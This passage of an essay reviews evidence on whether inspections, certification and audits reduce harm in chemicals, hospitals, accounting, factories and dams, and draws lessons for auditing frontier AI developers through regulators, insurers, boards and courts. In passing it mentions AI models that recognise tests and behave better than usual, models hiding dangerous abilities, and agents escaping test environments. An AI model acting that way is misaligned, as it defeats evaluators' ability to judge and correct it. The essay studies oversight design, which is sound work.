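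The same two economists reached a much more favourable result for accidents. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, their main method shows 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, shows only 0.66 fewer. Both point the same way, but an estimate that changes more than fourfold with the method isn't a reliable guide to the size of the benefit. These accidents were also uncommon. A workplace accident had to kill someone or put at least three people in hospital before an employer had to report it, according to slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

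An unchecked promise seems to have worked better for accidents than for pollution, perhaps because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. For AI, this suggests that developers will manage risks to their own business, such as the theft of a model, more carefully than risks to strangers.

### The chemical industry after certification became compulsory

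The association first tried having companies review one another, starting in 1996, but the reviewers weren't there to identify violations. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe how a campaign group tested the industry's openness by asking 192 member plants nine questions about policies they had promised to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine. When the group tried again in 1998, after the peer reviews had started, a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

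In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent outsiders, as critics of self-regulation had asked. The requirement took effect in 2005. All members had to complete their first certification by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists impartial checks among the features of successful programmes. He also cites a government report that credited his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care fulfil its promise.

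The two main studies of certification found no such success. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

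The accident study might have missed a modest benefit. Suppose that 400 certified plants would normally have 96 serious accidents in six years. Chance alone could easily move that total up or down by about 20, so a programme that prevented one accident in ten, or about 10 in total, would be very hard to detect. Emissions are easier to study because every plant reports them every year, although the plants take the measurements themselves.

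Li and colleagues suggested in their 2014 draft that certification did not reduce accidents because plants already had good reasons to prevent them. They expected it to help more with pollution, where self-regulation had failed, and cited early evidence of this benefit. The 2019 study, by two of the same researchers and a colleague, did not support that expectation.

A better explanation may be that a company could be certified with low goals. The certifiers examined whether it had a management system for setting goals, carrying them out and correcting mistakes, not how demanding those goals were. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard under which Anthropic is certified, works in much the same way.

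Li and colleagues cite two other studies that did find better environmental performance at plants certified under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. But those plants chose to seek certification, so their managers may have been keener to improve in the first place.

According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 member facilities still undergo third-party audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, we can't tell how much the audits contributed to that reduction.

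### Hospitals while the inspectors are there

To treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, American hospitals can either pay a private body to accredit them or have a state agency inspect them. Miranda Lam and colleagues compared patient outcomes in the two groups in *Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (2018), using records of more than four million patients at 4,400 hospitals.

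Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent of those at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 per cent at state-inspected ones. The difference, four deaths per 1,000 patients, didn't meet the threshold for statistical significance that Lam and colleagues had set in advance. After common operations, the death rate was 2.4 per cent in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

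The study therefore gives little reason to think private accreditation is better or much worse than public inspection. It can't show whether either saves lives, because every hospital in it had one or the other. Hospitals also chose their inspectors, and the state-inspected ones were typically smaller and more rural, so statistical adjustments may not have removed all the differences between the groups.

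The Joint Commission, the largest accrediting body, inspects hospitals without warning, usually for about a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017), by Michael Barnett and colleagues, directly measured one effect of these inspections. It compared Medicare patients admitted during the inspections with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after, using data on 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

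Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points. Across about 245,000 admissions, that is roughly 290 fewer deaths, although the true number could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. At major teaching hospitals the gap was about three times as wide. Several standard measures of patient safety, such as certain infections, didn't change, so nobody knows what the staff did differently.

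The improvement disappeared when the inspectors left, which is discouraging for a system built on occasional visits. Accreditation may still have a lasting benefit, since hospitals that expect another visit may keep their standards higher all year than they would without inspections. Barnett and colleagues couldn't measure that effect because all the hospitals they studied were subject to inspection.

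Inspections can fail even when government inspectors have the power to punish, if the company can warn its staff that inspectors have arrived and can delay the penalties. Managers at the Upper Big Branch coal mine deliberately hid hazards from inspectors before the 2010 explosion. Federal investigators found that staff warned the miners underground when inspectors arrived, and that the company recorded hazards in a separate book while keeping them out of the official safety record. Inspectors issued 515 citations and orders at the mine in 2009, but the owner contested many of its penalties, which delayed tougher action.

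An evaluator who works inside an AI developer for months, as METR does at Anthropic, may preserve some of the benefit of inspection that hospitals lose after a week. But staff may stop noticing the evaluator, and a model that recognises a test may still behave better than usual.

### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues model their proposed "auditor of auditors" on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It can fine audit firms and bar them from auditing those companies. Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB offers some evidence of what supervision can do under that arrangement.

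Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could inspect some of these auditors but not others, because some governments, including China's, refused to allow inspections on their territory. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences between the two groups before inspections began.

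These measures are indirect, since an auditor who gives more warnings may simply be more cautious. Countries that refused inspections might also have changed in other ways during the period.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to surprising profit figures after the PCAOB began its inspections, which suggests that investors had come to trust the figures more. The board inspected different audit firms at different times, so a general change in the stock market is unlikely to explain the result. This doesn't show that the figures became more accurate, however.

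Two decades of PCAOB inspections haven't made audits uniformly good. Inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Auditors have also tried to cheat on the inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the PCAOB, and some of its partners and employees obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. They then revised the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors came. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Anyone who rechecks AI audits would have to keep secret which ones they plan to check, which is harder in a small field where people move between assessors, developers and government.

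### Two certified sites

In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. A local subcontractor had done the inspection. About three weeks later the factory burned down, killing more than 250 people. Barred windows and locked exits had trapped workers inside.

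A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. No factory audit could have predicted the arson, but a competent one should have found that people wouldn't be able to get out in a fire. The factory's main customer, a German discount chain, had little direct knowledge of the building. Certificates are most useful to distant customers like this, who are also the least likely to notice when one is wrong.

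The mining company Vale owned a dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, that held back mining waste. In 2018 TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company working for Vale, certified that the dam was stable, even though the engineers had the information to know otherwise. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, and the mud killed 270 people.

A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failure. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the most relevant kind of collapse, while experts convened by Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In an email that investigators later obtained, one of TÜV SÜD's engineers predicted that the dam would fall short and that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. Brazilian prosecutors said that Vale had replaced an earlier consultant that refused to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

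Public inspection offered little protection. Brazil's mining regulator reportedly had about 35 inspectors for some 790 dams of this type, so it relied heavily on certificates that mining companies had paid for. An expert panel hired by Vale later found that the dam's instruments had shown no clear sign of trouble beforehand, so the calculation was the best warning available, and the certificate hid it. If TÜV SÜD had published its result of 1.09 next to the recommended 1.3, another engineer could have raised the alarm.

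The two disasters show different ways certification can fail. The inspector in Karachi missed an obvious danger or didn't report it, and better training or a second visit might have helped. At Brumadinho, more skill wouldn't have helped, because the engineers understood the danger but worked for the company that wanted the dam certified. These cases don't show how often certification fails, since certified factories and dams where nothing goes wrong get little attention.

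### What the more successful systems have in common

The table compares the systems for which there are measured results.

| System | Who checks | Consequences of a bad result | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | State inspectors | Fines for ordinary hazards | Fewer and less costly injuries |
| Extra inspections in Gujarat | State inspectors | Severe penalties, mainly for extreme polluters | Little change in average emissions |
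| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members themselves, then their peers | Expulsion in theory | Pollution no better, or worse; possibly fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Private certifiers | Membership depends on a certificate | None detected on pollution or accidents |
| Hospital accreditation | Private accreditors, without warning | Possible loss of accreditation | Slightly fewer deaths during visits |
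| Financial auditors | PCAOB inspectors | Fines and bans | Better audits, by indirect measures |

The clearest improvements came where ordinary faults were likely to be penalized, as in California and in the Pennsylvania inspections that reduced injuries. In Gujarat, penalties were severe but unlikely for most plants. Responsible Care's threat of expulsion was weaker still, because the association hadn't expelled any member for poor performance by the time King and Lenox studied the program.

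Examining the danger itself also seems to help. A workplace inspector looks for an unguarded machine, while a Responsible Care certifier looked for a system meant to manage dangers. An auditor at an AI developer could test whether an environment is cut off from the internet, or check that the company has a policy on the subject. The test is much closer to what worked in California.

No study has varied these features one at a time, and the industries differ in many other ways. For example, the government already regulated American chemical plants when certification began, so private certifiers may have had fewer easy improvements left to find.

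The most successful inspectors worked for governments, but private checks can also work if someone with power acts on them. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Laura Boudreau reports an experiment with 84 clothing factories in Bangladesh. At a randomly chosen group of these factories, foreign retailers enforced a local law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories complied better and their committees became more effective. The retailers had power because they could stop buying from factories that ignored them.

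America's nuclear power companies have a private inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox attribute its apparent success partly to the government regulator behind it. The institute had twice passed critical findings to the regulator, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know enough to judge a company.

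O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations assessed under compulsion tend to do the minimum. Responsible Care's compulsory certificates fit that warning, but California's inspections were also compulsory, and they reduced injuries. Compulsory assessment can therefore improve safety, but companies do the minimum when that is enough to pass.

### Counting injuries and preventing catastrophes

All the successes in the table involve frequent harms or faults. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9 per cent fall in injuries because hundreds of employers reported injuries year after year. AI catastrophes are too rare for a similar study to detect a change in their rate.

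Suppose that five developers are audited and five are not, and that audits cut a developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Researchers would need about 460 years of data to distinguish that benefit from luck by the usual statistical standard, because they would have to observe about 23 catastrophes at the unaudited developers and 12 at the audited ones.

Researchers would therefore have to count smaller events, such as agents that leave their test environment or filters that stop working. There are already enough of these to study, judging by what OpenAI told California's attorney general about its tests. The nuclear industry has similarly long tracked emergency reactor shutdowns, which fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. But all the nuclear operators belonged to the inspection institute,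 and government rules tightened after Three Mile Island, so researchers can't tell from these figures how much the institute contributed to the decline.

The rate of small accidents can also be a poor guide to the risk of large ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so a company can get better at preventing one while neglecting the other. Similarly, a developer whose chatbot gives fewer rude or false answers hasn't necessarily become better at controlling agents that can hack.

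The comparison with other industries is closer when a minor fault and a catastrophe could have the same cause. The open internet connection behind Anthropic's three breaches could have led to something much worse with a more capable model. So could a filter that nobody switched on, or a safety test that staff skipped before a release. Evidence from other industries gives reasonable grounds to expect that inspectors who look for such faults, and can penalize companies for them, would make them less common.

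The evidence from other industries is much less useful for judging whether audits would catch a model that hides a dangerous ability, or a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. Fire inspectors know to check for blocked exits because people have died behind them. AI auditors would have to recognise some dangers before the first disaster, and no inspection system studied here has been shown to do that.

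## What regulators, insurers and boards could do with an audit report

Inspections in other industries reduced harm mainly when someone with power acted on the findings. For a frontier developer, that could be a regulator who can sue it, an insurer who can refuse to cover it, or a board that can stop a release.

### Regulators

A regulator with a small staff has to choose which developers to investigate and then prove that a company broke the law. A published report can help it choose. OpenAI's report, for example, left out the risk tiers the company had promised. But a published report rarely proves what a company did internally.

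An auditor's full report could give an attorney general proof that a developer broke a safety commitment. It might show that a promised safety review took place four days after a model's launch, and include the name of the manager who approved the release without it. The attorney general would then know which documents to demand and whom to question. A summary might contain only the phrase "one deviation in release procedures", which is enough to prompt a letter but not to decide whether a case is worth bringing.

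The Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed guarantees the state's authorities only a redacted copy of an audit report. But it also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests when the authorities hold them, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain them sometimes, perhaps by subpoena.

An audit can also affect a developer's legal defence. Illinois forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A developer will struggle to use that defence if it repeats a claim after its auditor has called it wrong, but will find it easier to use with a clean report, even if the auditor was careless.

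Regulators sometimes act on assessors' findings. After the assessor of Facebook's privacy programme reported gaps, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed in 2023 to bar the company from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied. Meta fought the proposal in court. The FTC had fewer chances to act under the original 2012 settlement, which required Facebook to submit only its first assessment and to provide later ones on request.

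British financial regulators can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person" under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator sets the questions, can choose the reviewer, and receives the report, while the firm pays. An AI regulator with this power could order a review of a single training run or contractor platform without waiting for the next yearly audit.

Officials may also scrutinize a company less after a clean report. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that American regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had reported their own environmental violations. The regulators' trust seems to have been justified, because those facilities later complied better and improved their environmental performance. But these companies had admitted a fault, which is a better reason for trust than a clean report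 from an auditor the company chose.

The Illinois attorney general doesn't have to defer to the auditor. The Act penalises a developer that fails to comply with its framework, and the penalty provision doesn't include the word "substantially", so the state could sue over a deviation that the auditor considered minor. The company would surely cite the auditor's finding in its defence. To avoid relying too much on auditors, an agency that can afford four investigations a year might use three on the companies with the worst reports and choose the fourth company at random from those with clean reports.

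### What insurers exclude

An insurer must decide whether to cover a company, up to what limit and at what price. Many American insurers are preparing to refuse claims that involve AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

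Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it, so the figure doesn't show how many policies contain one. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead stating explicitly that their policies cover AI.

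Most existing policies are less clear than either approach. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned leading insurers that exclusions would increase disputes and that it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

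The largest developers, by contrast, can't buy enough cover. Specialist insurers told the Journal that these companies could face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, which is 5 per cent of the $1 billion in damage that Illinois treats as catastrophic. Anthropic acknowledged in the registration statement for its share sale that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

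### Insurance that depends on a certificate

Insurers already use what companies write about themselves. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that a company's answers about how it governs AI can become warranties, which an insurer may use to deny a claim. Underwriters now ask for model cards and evaluation results. An audit could make the company less likely to give a wrong answer and the insurer less likely to price a policy on one.

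A few insurers go further and tie cover to outside tests. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) announced a joint product with at least $25 million of cover for AI liability, supported by certification of the customer's model. The clearest example is a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the company first had to pass more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and the results enabled insurers to offer the policy.

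AIUC is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the certificate follows the company's own standard, AIUC-1. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI needs independent testers, as the car industry did, because "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls for AI agents in areas such as safety, security and reliability. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter.

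This check is more frequent than the Illinois audit, but AIUC has too many roles to be an ideal independent assessor. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The customer decides which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also helps customers fix gaps before it tests them.

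AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because claims against certified agents would cost the company money. That reason is weaker if others share the loss. AIUC's announcement says that "leading insurers" offer the cover, so they would bear at least some of the cost of a bad certificate. There might be another conflict if a frontier developer sought the certificate, because Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann as an AIUC investor.

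AIUC is also one of AVERI's donors, and two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require frontier developers to have explicit AI cover before buying from them. That would create business for AIUC, which sells such cover. The paper has dozens of other authors and the proposal may be right, but AVERI shouldn't be the only source of evidence that insurers want audits. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits from developers, and told reporters that "insurance moves fast", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

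Evidence from liability insurance for directors and executives suggests more caution. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that business for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). They found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered or to make them manage risk better, even though the insurers had to pay when shareholders won a lawsuit. An AI insurer might likewise use an audit to set the premium without checking whether the company had fixed the faults it found.

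### Why an audit can't replace a loss history

Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims. If 10,000 customer-service agents produce 200 claims in a year, an insurer can estimate that the yearly claim rate is between about 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. It can then charge enough to cover the claims and its costs.

There is no such record for catastrophes. If ten developers operated for five years without one, the insurer would have 50 developer-years of experience. That spotless record would be very likely if each developer's true risk were 0.1 per cent a year, but there would still be a 5 per cent chance of it if the risk were 5.8 per cent. For a policy that pays $1 billion after a catastrophe, the expected yearly cost would be $1 million at the lower risk and $58 million at the higher.

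An audit can help an insurer compare developers without showing the general level of risk. It might convince the insurer that one developer is half as risky as another, which would justify charging it half as much, but the insurer might still not know whether the riskier developer should pay $1 million or $58 million. Audits that recorded near misses in the same way every year would eventually help insurers estimate the general level of risk too, though developers change their models so quickly that old figures may be a poor guide to new products.

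Insurers also need losses to be fairly independent of one another. Fires at different restaurants usually are, but a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. An auditor might find the fault, or at least identify which customers depend on the same model, but couldn't make their losses independent.

Insurers have previously covered dangerous technologies that had no loss history. When American companies began building commercial nuclear reactors in the 1950s, private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per reactor. In 1957, Congress added a government indemnity of $500 million and limited the operators' liability. Some insurance officials want a similar government backstop for AI, according to the Journal. It would make sense for the government to require audits in return, because a developer that doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster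 has less reason to prevent one.

### A board's duty to monitor

A board has to decide whether management has the risks under control and, sometimes, whether to overrule it. Directors can read the company's published safety report and they receive private briefings, but both come from management.

Delaware law governs the directors of many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors can be personally liable if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it produces. Carelessness alone isn't enough, so shareholders seldom win these cases.

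Several of the shareholder suits that courts have allowed to proceed involved safety. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria that killed three people in 2015. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed in 2019 because the board appeared to have had no system for overseeing food safety. Managers had given the directors some favourable reports and withheld alarming ones, a problem that an auditor reporting directly to the board would have remedied.

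An audit report also makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance. If the auditor writes that nobody tested a filter, and the directors do nothing, a shareholder could argue that they ignored a clear warning. The argument would be stronger where the law requires a developer to follow its own framework. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging ordinary business risks, but much less reluctant when directors ignored a breach of law.

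The duty protects outsiders only indirectly. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, usually after the harm, and any money goes to the company. Insurers may pay instead of the directors, as they did when Boeing's directors settled a suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021.

### The audit-committee model and the White House Accord

American securities law gives a listed company's financial auditor direct access to independent directors. Since 2002, an audit committee that excludes executives has had to hire, pay and oversee the auditor, and settle its disagreements with management. The committee can also hire its own advisers at the company's expense. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company doesn't deal with it properly, the auditor must report to the full board, which has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board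 doesn't, the auditor must send the commission its report, whether or not it resigns.

The White House Accord uses part of this structure. According to the National Law Review, an independent committee of each company's board should receive reports from an internal team and an external auditor, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. But the accord doesn't specify how the committee should work or what it must do about a serious finding. The accord also doesn't require anyone to alert the government if the committee does nothing.

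Boards respond to bad audit findings, at least when the findings are public. Chan Li, Lili Sun and Michael Ettredge reported in 2010 that companies whose auditors criticised their financial controls were more likely to replace their finance chief the following year. Replacing the finance chief was linked to better controls only when the new one was better qualified. The White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so its committees would face less pressure from investors.

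Even a well-designed committee can fail. A former dean of Stanford's business school chaired Enron's audit committee, but a Senate investigation concluded in 2002 that the directors had missed or ignored many warning signs.

### When the board wants speed

An audit can ensure that a company's directors know about a danger, but they may discuss it, decide the risk is worth taking and release the model anyway. Delaware courts generally won't second-guess an informed decision that directors make in good faith, unless the directors knowingly break the law.

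Shareholders may want a fast release as much as the board does if it is likely to earn them billions and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The board also chooses the auditor, so giving that job to a board committee instead of management helps only if the committee wants to hear bad news.

OpenAI accepted a partial remedy in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose its reorganisation. The conditions included giving the company's safety committee the power to halt a release and requiring directors to put the company's mission before shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. An auditor's report would be most useful to a committee with that kind of power and duty. A legislature could go further by requiring the auditor to tell a regulator when a board fails to fix a dangerous fault, much as securities law does for illegal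 acts.

According to the Journal, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers might sometimes deny cover to directors and executives because of a safety problem reported internally under the accord. Directors who feared losing their cover would have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to prefer an auditor who put less in writing.

### An audit as a defence in court

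An audit could help a developer that harms someone show a court that it took reasonable care. California's SB 813 went through three versions of this idea, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. The earliest gave a certified developer an affirmative defence, meaning that it could escape liability by proving that its model was certified when the injury occurred. The second made the court presume that a certified developer had been careful, unless the injured person produced enough evidence to the contrary.

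The law Newsom signed is much weaker. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI. A law firm writing on Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. No developer can benefit yet, because the state hasn't identified the standards.

The wording applies to any audit, whatever the auditor found. A developer could therefore cite an audit that criticised it, but the injured person would then point to the criticism. A developer that ignored an audit's findings could be worse off in court than if it had never been audited.

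American courts have long treated industry custom in a similar way. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't escape liability just because every other developer buys an equally superficial audit.

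The legal benefit gives developers a reason to hire auditors voluntarily, but it may lead them to choose less thorough ones. Say a developer expects to pay an average of $10 million a year in damages, and can choose between a light audit for $500,000 and a thorough one for $1 million. The audit prices are close to Brundage and colleagues' estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2, but the other figures are invented. If courts give both audits the same weight, and either reduces expected damages by 20 per cent, or $2 million, the developer will choose the cheaper one. If the light audit reduces them by only 5 per cent, it just pays for itself, and the thorough one becomes the better buy.

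An insurer might make the same mistake as the courts. It pays when a developer it covers loses a lawsuit, so it would offer a discount for any certificate that helped persuade juries, even one that prevented no accidents. Neither the developer nor the insurer would then have much reason to want a stricter auditor.

California's AB 1405 provides a partial safeguard by requiring reports on the audits it covers to describe their limitations and the measures for correcting any deficiencies. An injured person could use the stated limitations to show that the auditor never examined the system that caused the harm. If a developer relies on its audit, judges could require it to give the other side the full report, not just the published summary, under a confidentiality order if necessary.
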